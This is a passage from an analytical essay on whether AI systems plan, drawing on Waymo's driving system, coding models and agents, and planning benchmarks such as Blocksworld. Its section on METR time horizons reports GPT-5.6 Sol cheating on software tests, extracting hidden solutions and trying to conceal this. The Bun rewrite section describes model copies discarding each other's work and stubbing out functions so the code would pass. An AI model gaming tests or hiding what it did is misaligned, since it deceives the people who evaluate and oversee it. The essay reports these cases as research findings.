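Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, combines the two designs in its system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the network merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of nearby objects. A second part is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images. Waymo trained it with the help of Google's Gemini model, then trained it further on its own driving data. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate layer in the car checks these paths.

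The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in simulation to improve the driving.

The system therefore predicts the behaviour of others and can reject a path that fails a check, so it partly meets Carlsmith's conditions. Waymo doesn't explain in its account whether the decoder compares several paths by their predicted results or usually produces one good path that the checks then approve, which would be closer to a well-trained habit with a safety check.

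Waymo also has a simulator for training and testing, called the Waymo World Model, but it does not describe the car as using it on the road. Waymo (2026) built the simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. It can produce camera and lidar data for events that the cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. After a real drive, engineers can also replay it in the simulator to examine the consequences of a different action, such as whether the car could safely have kept going where it yielded.

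Tesla uses an end-to-end system, while NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write out their reasoning and choose a path. Written reasoning is easier to read than activations, but it is evidence of planning only if the path depends on it. A network could choose its path without planning and still produce a plausible explanation. An experimenter could test this by changing "the oncoming car is slowing" to "the oncoming car is speeding up" in the reasoning and checking whether the model still turns.

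Waymo reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. The comparison covers more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

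These figures measure how often the cars crash, and a car can avoid most crashes by tracking nearby objects and keeping its distance. They are weak evidence of how well the cars handle unusual scenes, because few of the miles include one. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 220 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. A completed trip doesn't always show what a car can do alone, because robotaxi companies use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps a car that is stuck or unsure.

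### Work zones, school buses and floods

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by banning Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city it serves. It said the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

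A driver who had never seen police hold back traffic would probably still work out that the road ahead was empty for a reason, because everyone else had stopped and the cars in front belonged to the police. A system that detects slow vehicles with free space around them may treat them as something to overtake. If that is what happened here, the car measured the positions and speeds correctly but did not infer that the police were holding back traffic.

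The construction incidents are harder to interpret. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways in May after similar incidents, recalled all 3,871 cars to change their software, and brought them back in July. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), which quotes the recall filing, the cars entered work zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because they failed to recognise the zone, or both.

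A car that doesn't recognise a work zone lacks some of the information its predictions need, while one that recognises the zone but gives more weight to avoiding some other hazard may be planning with badly chosen priorities. So driving through the cones doesn't by itself show that a car doesn't plan, or that it failed to recognise what the cones were for. The problem returned after a software update, which suggests that the update dealt with some kinds of work zone but not with the general idea that people may be working in a closed lane.

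Missing understanding explains the school-bus failures less well. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's chief executives, had called an earlier case an "edge case". School buses are common, though, and the law on passing them is simple. A car could obey it by following a rule about flashing lights, without knowing what a school is. Broad understanding would still have helped if the rule failed, because the car would have had a second reason to stop, which is that children might be about to cross.

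CBS News also mentions Waymo cars shutting down in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut. A power cut can put out the traffic lights at many junctions at once. Human drivers usually know why the lights are dark and take turns. For a car that can't interpret the scene, stopping is cautious and much better than driving on, but many stopped cars can block a city's streets. Here the cars probably registered uncertainty when they should have, but had no good way to continue.

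In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Three months earlier, the company had published a simulated scene of a flooded suburban street with floating furniture to show what its World Model could produce. A company can thus have a model that represents floods in great detail while its cars still drive into them. A car's planning depends on the knowledge it uses when it chooses a path.

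These examples are all failures that became public, from a service that provides more than half a million passenger trips a week, so we can't use them to estimate how often the cars handle strange scenes well. But they show that cars with very low crash rates can still make mistakes that few attentive people would make.

### Did driving need broad understanding after all?

Since Carlsmith gave driving as an example, Waymo has added a language model to its driving system, which might mean that driving needs big-picture understanding after all.

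Waymo's explanation supports this reading. The company says that the vision-language model helps with rare and complex scenes, and gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lanes around the vehicle are clear, a system that only looks for free space would drive past. The language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Engineers could write a rule for burning vehicles, but they would also need rules for floods, fallen power lines and police holding back traffic, and the list has no obvious end. General knowledge about the world covers many of these cases, including some that nobody thought of.

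The language model may instead be useful but not necessary. GIGAFLOW's policy has six million parameters and no knowledge of anything besides roads and vehicles, yet it handles dense simulated traffic. Waymo may have chosen a language model because it was cheaper than collecting examples of every rare event. In that case, Waymo had an incentive of the kind Carlsmith described to use one, but didn't have to. Waymo's post doesn't compare the car with and without the language model, so we can't tell how much the model contributes. Adding it also didn't prevent the failures of 2026.

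The second reading is more convincing for ordinary driving. Lane following, merging and left turns seem to need good short-term predictions and little else, so Carlsmith's example has held up well for these tasks. For a car that has to go anywhere, in any conditions, without help, the first reading is more convincing. The known failures occur mostly where the meaning of a scene matters more than its geometry, and the repeated trouble with work zones suggests that fixing such failures one at a time is slow. The best test would be to run the same car with and without the language model in situations that neither its training nor its rules cover, and count the mistakes.

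Even if driving requires this kind of understanding, strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense requires much more. A system can know that a burning car is dangerous without knowing what it could achieve with more computing power, or by stopping people from switching it off. A driving system might acquire such knowledge anyway. Carlsmith pointed out that training on large amounts of internet text seems ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation, and a component trained using Gemini may add a lot of knowledge that driving never requires. But the car would also have to use that knowledge to plan, and Waymo describes a much narrower role for the language model.

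## Does writing a complex program take planning, and do language models do it?

The early lines of a program often make sense only because of later ones, which is the main reason to think that programming takes foresight. Here is a short function, in the programming language Python, that works out how many rooms a list of meetings needs:

```python
import heapq

def rooms_needed(meetings):
    ends = []
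    for start, end in sorted(meetings):
        if ends and ends[0] <= start:
            heapq.heapreplace(ends, end)
        else:
            heapq.heappush(ends, end)
    return len(ends)
```

The first line loads heapq, a library that keeps the smallest item of a list at the front, but the code doesn't use it until the middle of the loop. The list `ends` starts empty and will hold the time each room becomes free. Sorting the meetings by start time helps only because the next line compares each start with the earliest of those times. For meetings from 9 to 10, 9 to 11 and 10 to 12, the function opens two rooms, reuses the first one at 10, and returns 2.

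A person could write the loop first and add the import afterwards, but a language model that writes from top to bottom has to choose the import before it writes any code that uses it. It might already represent the loop in its activations at that point. Or its training data might include many scheduling programs that begin with this import, so that once the import is there, a loop that uses it is the most likely continuation. In that case, each line would follow from the lines before it, and the finished function would still look as if someone had designed it.

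### One attempt or many

GPT-3 and Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained further on code, wrote code one token after another, without running or revising it. *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested a Codex model on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short programming problems. The model solved 48.1 percent of them at the first attempt.

One problem asked for the nth number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number (a number in the series where each is the sum of the previous two). The model's program listed the first five answers, which the problem gave as examples, and then calculated Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime. The model had started writing without preparing for the requirement that the numbers be prime.

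AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, made up for bad attempts by generating a huge number of programs for each problem. It discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement and submitted a few of the rest. Even a few attempts help a lot. When Jiang and colleagues had the Codex model write ten programs for each problem, at least one was correct 75 percent of the time.

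AlphaCode as a whole might count as a planner, even though the network that writes its programs doesn't need any foresight. It runs candidate programs in private and submits ones that did well, much as AlphaGo tries out moves on an internal board. If the submission is the action, the test run is a very accurate model of its result. The same procedure would be trial and error on a live website, where every attempt affects real customers.

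### Writing the plan first

Jiang and colleagues also had the model write a plan before the code. They showed it eight problems with short numbered plans, asked it to plan a solution to a new problem, and then gave it the new problem together with its plan. For the prime Fibonacci problem, the model wrote a four-step plan, and the resulting program had a separate function for recognising primes.

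The plan raised first-attempt success from 48.1 to 60.3 percent, but some of that gain came from the examples. A model that saw eight solved problems without plans reached 52.6 percent, so the plans themselves added 7.7 points, or about a dozen problems. On a version of HumanEval with over 100 extra tests per problem, they added only 2 points.

The table compares four methods on the original problems. In "detailed commentary", the model first wrote an account of the solution nearly as detailed as the code. In "plan from a correct solution", the model received a plan extracted from a working program with another prompt.

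| Method | First attempt correct | At least one of ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 48.1% | 75.0% |
| Detailed commentary, then code | 53.9% | 68.6% |
| Model's own plan, then code | 60.3% | 76.3% |
| Plan from a correct solution, then code | 74.4% | 89.1% |

The benefit of the model's own plan almost disappears when the model gets ten attempts, so planning and repeated guessing seem partly interchangeable on problems this short. The plan helped most on the hardest third of the problems, where it raised first-attempt success from 31.1 to 50.2 percent. On the easiest third, success rose from 65.2 to 71.2 percent.

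A smaller Codex model scored 34 percent without a plan, 30.1 percent with its own plans and 44.9 percent with the larger model's plans. So a model can use a plan that it couldn't have written.

These plans don't show much planning in Carlsmith's sense, because the model wrote down the single most probable plan and never compared it with another. Writing the steps first may help simply because the model can then take later parts of the program into account when it chooses its first line of code.

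The PlanSearch method has a language model write many plans for each problem. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) first asked a model for observations about a problem, usually three to six. They took every set of up to two observations and asked the model what else followed from each set. Four observations, for example, give eleven sets: the empty one, four singles and six pairs. After a second round of this, the model turned each combination into a solution in words, and then into code. They also told the model to assume that each solution was wrong and write an alternative. This produced about 300 to 400 programs per problem.

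Wang and colleagues tested PlanSearch on contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3 percent on its first attempt. When it wrote 200 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 55.6 percent of the problems without PlanSearch and 77 percent with it. PlanSearch uses more computation per program, but with enough total computation it still outperformed the other methods given the same amount. It hardly helped OpenAI's o1-mini, which already reasons at length before it answers. With 200 attempts per problem, o1-mini solved 90.8 percent without PlanSearch and 91.3 percent with it.

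An earlier experiment in the same study suggests why plans matter. The researchers had a small model write five solution ideas for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs for each idea. The programs for a given idea tended to be nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, so the choice of idea largely determined whether a program worked, as the choice of heapq does in the meeting rooms problem.

PlanSearch, however, makes that choice by writing programs for all the plans and testing them, without predicting which plan will work. Many of its observations are false. Its gains correlated closely with the variety of ideas behind the programs, and it made several models' first attempts worse. Wang and colleagues call any high-level thought that helps a model reach a solution "planning", a much looser definition than Carlsmith's. They also describe coding as complex enough to benefit from exploring plans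 without requiring it, which is the weaker of the claims people make when they say a task needs planning.

### Looking for plans inside a coding model

A model that doesn't write out a plan might still have one in its activations. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) looked for such plans in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while it wrote short Python functions. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into thousands of features, many of them tied to a recognisable word or idea.

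A feature has to pass two tests to count as planning. First, it must promote a token that the model will write later and that doesn't appear in the prompt. Second, when the researchers suppress the feature early on, the next token must change, at least one token on the way to the later one must change, and the later one must disappear. If a feature has an effect only just before the token it promotes, the model is improvising.

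One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item. The model's solution contains the expression `x[1]`, which picks out the second item because Python counts from zero. A feature was already promoting the "1" eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, left out the rule for sorting, and failed the test. As with the import, there is no reason to write the comma unless something follows it.

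Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not label the other 36 as either. The model switched between the two even from one token to the next, and they found no clear rule for when it planned. The same model improvised in a rhyming task in which a larger model had planned.

The version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to follow instructions solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it promoted two later tokens, one from the right formula and one from a wrong formula. Suppressing the token from the wrong formula led the model to the right answer. So planning, as this test defines it, can go wrong, and it may be why some tasks are hard for the weaker model. The planned tasks could also be harder for other reasons.

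One of the examples has a problem. The task was to find the nth tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a pyramid with a triangular base), and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. A language model's activations at a word depend only on that word and the ones before it. At "find", the model evidently hadn't read what it was supposed to find, so it can't have had a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature may have damaged its reading of the instructions and so led to a different program. The researchers excluded edits that produced nonsense, but an edit can produce a sensible program of the wrong kind without removing a plan.

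The sorting example doesn't have this problem, and it is reasonable evidence that the model sometimes prepares for a token several steps away. But the test shows only that the model commits to a later token, not that it compares alternatives. Eight tokens is also less than a line of code. The study doesn't show a model choosing a data structure to suit what the program will need a hundred lines later.

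*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions without writing out any reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. For frontier models, this length has doubled about every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* applied the method to a newer model, but had to assume that the model would fail all the longest problems because there weren't enough long benchmarks. Models can clearly do more and more without written reasoning, but a large program takes a person far longer than three minutes to write. The models that write large programs also write a lot of other text along the way and use tools.

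### Do coding agents follow plans?

A coding agent can open files, run commands, read the error messages and try again. Developers usually give it a plan to follow. The standard plan for fixing a bug is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change with tests.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by agents to fix real bugs and checked whether they followed such plans. They tested four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Their compliance score is

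PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

where PPC is the share of the plan's steps that the agent performs, POC is the share that it performs in the right order, and PPF falls below 1 if it adds other kinds of step. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result has skipped two of the four steps. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

The agents followed the plan to varying degrees, and every model fixed fewer bugs without it. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the results. Even without a plan, Devstral-small, a small coding model, and GPT-5 mini followed most of the standard steps, while the two DeepSeek models often just found the code and changed it. When the researchers told Devstral-small to change the code before reproducing the bug, it usually still reproduced the bug first. Liu and colleagues attribute these routines to training.

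It is hard to tell a good routine from a plan, because the standard steps work for almost any bug. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and stuck more closely to the plan when the problem was hard. This behaviour could have come from judging that a test wasn't worth the effort, or from having learned to skip that step whenever the bug report was detailed.

The agents performed worse when the researchers removed a step from the plan than when they removed the whole plan, although DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because it often failed to use its tools correctly. The result suggests that the agents weren't checking the plan against its likely results. A planner could notice the missing step and fill it in, and the agents sometimes did, but not reliably enough to avoid the drop in performance.

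Each model fixed a few bugs only when it had no plan. In these cases, the researchers found that the plan had led the model to write a faulty test, which it then repeatedly tried to pass. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote the right fix, though Liu and colleagues warn that it may have known the fix from its training data. On a newer set of bugs that models are less likely to have seen, compliance fell by 13 percent on average.

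People wrote all these plans. An agent might be better at following a plan it wrote itself, since the plan would match its habits, but it would then be harder to tell whether the plan had any influence. In practice, people still direct much of the work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers kept control of agents through detailed prompts, staged plans and constant supervision.

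### What happens when agents extend their own code

Planning should matter more as a program grows, because an early shortcut makes every later change harder. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests this by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. It tracks "structural erosion", in which a growing share of the program's decisions sits in functions that were already complicated, and "verbosity", which is duplicated or unnecessary code. Agents tend to add new logic to an existing function instead of writing a separate one.

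*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that both measures rise in most runs. Telling the agents to write good code makes the first version cleaner, but the code then deteriorates at the same rate as it does without that instruction.

We would expect this of a system that solves each task without preparing for the next. For example, if the meeting-room function later has to say which room each meeting is in, an agent might add a second list and update it alongside the first, when it would have been simpler to store room numbers with the end times. But an agent could also plan well and not value tidy code. Training often rewards programs that pass tests, so the agent may choose its actions with little regard for how easy the program will be to change later. Human programmers also take shortcuts that they can see will cause trouble later.

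### How long a task can agents complete?

Despite these weaknesses, agents complete much longer programming tasks than they could a few years ago. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model is predicted to have a 50 percent chance of completing. METR estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks.

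Time horizons used to double about every seven months. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for recent models is closer to three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few tasks of that length.

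Cheating makes the measurement even harder. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited flaws in the test setup, extracted solutions it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested.

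A model that cheats gets the result without the work the task was supposed to require, but it may still plan ahead. Hiding the evidence makes sense only if someone might look for it, so a successful cheat could involve more planning than an honest solution. The model could also cheat out of habit, if training happened to reward such tricks, and the score would be the same in each case.

Even success without cheating is little evidence of foresight, because the time horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how far ahead the model looks. A person may spend an hour thinking through a design before writing any code. An agent may write something at once, run the tests, fix the first error and repeat this 200 times. It never has to look further ahead than the next error. This works because mistakes in code usually do little harm and can be undone, and a failed test often shows where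 the problem is. Success at programming is therefore weak evidence that a model can do tasks that allow few attempts, such as launching a product.

### Moving Bun to a new language

When a language model writes a large program, much of the foresight can come from outside the model, as the best-documented large project of 2026 shows. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many such errors. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at the same time.

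The new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year, and puts the cost at about $165,000. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't neutral, but the main result is easy to check. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the new version of Bun with the names of 563 Rust files.

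Sumner made the two decisions he considered most important. He would translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and the new code would follow the old as closely as possible. The existing program therefore supplied the design. Whoever translated a file didn't have to work out which data structures the rest of Bun would need, because people had chosen them years earlier. Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

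Bun also already had a thorough set of tests, with more than a million checks, that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. After the first draft, the compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies of the model divided up and fixed. They then worked through the failing tests, and within two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Because each error was a small job, the list of errors took the place of a plan.

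The model's mistakes suggest that it often worked towards the immediate goal. Early on, several copies ran commands that hid or discarded one another's work, until Sumner banned those commands. When he wanted every part of the program to compile, the model replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors but left the functions to be written later. He fixed this by telling the reviewers, which were other copies of the model, to reject code that needed a long comment to justify it.

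In another case, the model wrote down a plan that nobody carried out. It set the size of a storage block to 64 and left a comment that a later phase would put in the proper value. As a result, the limit on the number of file names that Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. This was one of 19 known errors that the translation introduced, all of which the team has since fixed.

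The project also contains some of the better evidence that language models can plan in writing. Two reviewers checked each change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. In one change, the new code handed a block of memory to another library, which would close it a moment later, but Rust would free the same memory immediately. The code compiled, but a reviewer that had seen only the change predicted that the library would use the freed memory and then free it a second time. The fix kept the memory in place until the library had finished with it.

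Here one copy of the model proposed an action and another predicted, without running anything, that it would turn out badly, so the system chose a different one. This comes close to meeting both of Carlsmith's conditions, and he allows that a system can plan even if none of its parts plans by itself. The reviewer may have just recognised a common type of bug, and Sumner picked this example because it was impressive, but the prediction was specific to the code.

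Writing a large program therefore seems to involve some planning, at least as current agents do it, but much less than the length of the task suggests. The evidence for planning is strongest where the agent reasons in text about what a particular change would do. It is weakest for the long-range choices that made programming look like a planning task, because people had already made most of those in the Bun project.

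Researchers could test those choices directly by asking two copies of an agent to write the same program and then extend it four times, telling only one copy in advance what the fourth extension will be. An agent that plans should use this information, for example by storing room numbers from the start, and should have less to rewrite at the end. If both copies write the same first version, the information did not affect the design, however well the finished programs do on the tests.

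## How well do language models solve problems that are built to require planning?

Software projects make it hard to test whether a model plans, because much of the foresight can come from people, existing code or error messages. Researchers in automated planning avoid this by using problems in which the solver gets the complete rules and has to find a sequence of actions, which a short program can check. In 2023, language models did badly on some of the easiest such problems. By 2026, the best models solved slightly more of the hard ones than specialised planning programs did.

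### A problem with three blocks

The best-known example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. With three blocks, the goal might be a tower with A on B and B on C. The starting state is a list of facts: C is on A, A and B are on the table, nothing is on C or B, and the hand is empty.

The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, take one off another block ("unstack") or place one on another block ("stack"). Each of these four actions has preconditions, facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, facts that the action changes. The hand can unstack C from A only if C is on A, nothing is on C, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds C, and nothing is on A.

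A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. The shortest valid plan here has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A robot that starts with "A on B" will clear A and put it on B, then have to take A off again to move B. It needs ten actions but still reaches the goal, because any move in Blocksworld can be undone.

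Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which puts the actions in one file and the objects, starting state and goal in another. This makes it easy to rename everything. If "unstack" becomes "k3v", "on" becomes "zop" and the blocks become "o1", "o2" and "o3", the problem no longer seems to be about blocks, but the same six actions solve it under their new names. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which treats names as arbitrary labels. A language model is trained on a lot of text about stacking things, but after renaming it can't rely on the familiar words and has to work from the stated preconditions and effects.

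Renaming the terms in a Blocksworld problem leaves its structure unchanged, so a model might still match the rules to Blocksworld and reproduce the usual way of solving it from its training data.

### From GPT-3 to o1

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University did much of the early testing. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they gave 600 Blocksworld problems to GPT-3 and to InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, and 250 to the open model BLOOM. No problem had more than five blocks, and most could be solved in eight actions or fewer. All three models did poorly. In a preliminary test, people found the shortest plan 70 percent of the time, so failing some of these problems doesn't show that a solver can't plan.

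The group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), also includes simpler tasks related to planning, such as restating a goal. GPT-4 did poorly on most of the Blocksworld tasks, and the researchers concluded that language models were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". Such reasoning is close to Carlsmith's condition (a), using a model of what actions lead to.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary language model at the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent of the standard Blocksworld problems. Such models solved at most a few percent on Mystery Blocksworld, a version with unrelated names, and none when the names were random strings. A solver that worked out consequences from the stated rules should have done about equally well on every version. It might sometimes lose track of strange names, but that hardly explains a fall from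 more than half to zero. Most of the success on the standard version must have depended on the familiar words.

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used model trained to write out long reasoning before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports its results on the same 600 problems, which have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 actions. An early version of o1 solved 97.8 percent of them with the usual names, 52.8 percent in the Mystery Blocksworld version, and 37.3 percent when random strings replaced the names. The last figure is the most informative because the researchers had just generated the strings, so o1 can't have seen that version in training.

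But o1 was slow, averaging 111 seconds per random-string problem. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 in about 0.27 seconds each.

### Kambhampati's case against planning

Kambhampati argues that ordinary language models are "approximate retrievers". A model trained on thousands of accounts of stacking blocks can write something that looks like a plan for stacking these blocks. But the way it generates text doesn't ensure that each action's preconditions hold, so the plan is likely to be valid only if the problem resembles ones in the training text. This accounts well for why performance collapses when a problem's terms are renamed, which would be hard to explain if the models were planning.

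On this view, asking the model to check its own plan doesn't help much, because the check relies on the same kind of retrieval that produced the plan. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites studies by Kaya Stechly and others, who found that models struggle to correct their own plans and that writing out their reasoning is of limited help.

Kambhampati thinks language models can help with planning. In an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo, a model proposes a plan and a separate program checks it. If the plan starts by picking up block A while block C is on top of it, the checker reports the problem and the model tries again. The user sees only plans that pass, so the combined system is sound, meaning that every plan it returns is valid, however unreliable the model is.

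His point about guarantees is hard to dispute. When a conventional planner can't solve a problem, it usually runs out of time or memory, whereas a language model may return a wrong plan that looks right. Even researchers who report much better results run every plan through a checker. But people plan all the time without a guarantee of being right, and Carlsmith's definition doesn't require one. The claim about retrieval is more relevant to whether models plan, and the results for o1 had already made it less convincing.

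### Language models against conventional planners

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems. They compared three language models with LAMA, a strong conventional planner that searches forward from the starting state. LAMA guides its search with "landmarks", which are facts that every valid plan must bring about at some point. In the three-block problem, one landmark is that the hand holds A.

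The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains. In Blocksworld, the problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,194 actions. Other domains involved elevators, delivery vehicles, planetary rovers and Sokoban. The language models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem.

In a 2026 revision, Corrêa and colleagues added newer models and planners. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

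| Solver | Usual names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | −6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| Best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners when the names were familiar, and nearly as many as the best planner when they were random. This is hard to explain if language models only retrieve plans, because the problems were new, the random names meant nothing, and some plans by the 2025 models had more than 500 actions. A solver that gets each action right 99 percent of the time and cannot correct itself would complete a 500-action plan less than once in a hundred attempts. The 2025 models must therefore choose actions very reliably or catch most of their mistakes before they answer.

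The totals don't show how much the results differed between domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 Blocksworld problems with the usual names and 28 with random ones, but in the elevator domain its score fell from 23 to 9. Some of this is probably chance, because each model had only one attempt per problem. Still, the small overall drop doesn't prove that the names had no effect on the model's performance.

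Language models also use far more computing power. LAMA ran on one processor core, while Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Nobody has a practical reason to replace a planner with a language model when the problem is already written in PDDL.

### Is the written reasoning a search?

The newer models write thousands of words before they give a plan, and that text could contain a search. On the three-block problem, a model might propose putting A on B first, write that this would trap B under A, and choose to move B first instead. A model that did this would meet both of Carlsmith's conditions.

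Alternatively, the model might write, "Put every block on the table, then build the tower from the bottom up." For the three-block problem, this recipe gives the same six actions. It works for any number of blocks, never needs more than four actions per block, and doesn't require the model to compare alternatives. We can't tell from the plan alone which method the model used.

Corrêa and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning in Blocksworld often follows the recipe of unstacking everything and then rebuilding. They also found that models sometimes recognised a domain even though every name in it was random. So a model can pass the renamed test by working out which puzzle it is facing and recalling a general method. This takes more than retrieving a similar plan, because the model has to apply the method to hundreds of blocks and keep track of where each one is. But it takes much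 less lookahead than you would expect from a plan of 500 actions, so the length of a plan, like METR's time horizons for software, is a poor guide to how far ahead the solver looked.

The results in other domains partly fit this explanation. In the Spanner domain, an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate, so picking up every spanner on the way is probably enough. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems, while LAMA solved only 15. In Sokoban, which has no such simple strategy, LAMA solved 21 problems and GPT-5 solved 15. Renaming reduced GPT-5's total to 7 and DeepSeek R1's from 10 to 0. The elevator problems fit the explanation less well. Carrying the passengers one at a time would solve them, yet GPT-5 solved only 35 of the 45, while LAMA solved them all. The plans can run to more than 1,400 actions, so the models may have made mistakes along the way.

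The amount of reasoning a model writes is also ambiguous evidence of planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote substantially more when the names were random. Renaming doesn't add possible moves, so a pure search would take no longer. The model had probably used the familiar names to guess good moves, and had to work harder to find those moves without them. But it might also have needed the extra text just to keep track of the random names. More reasoning didn't always help. DeepSeek R1 took over 30 minutes on a handful of renamed problems and got every one wrong.

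One way to tell whether a model is searching for a plan or following a recipe is to count only the shortest plans as correct, since unstacking and rebuilding everything often wastes moves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) does this, and also translates Blocksworld into an equivalent problem without blocks, about paths through a network of points. Another way is to add a rule that limits how many blocks may stand on the table at once. A model that always unstacks everything will then fail, while one that works from the rules should find another plan whenever there is one. Researchers could also edit a prediction in the model's reasoning, as they could with a driving model, and see whether the plan changes.

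A recipe on the page doesn't rule out latent planning, since the network may look ahead before it writes anything.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

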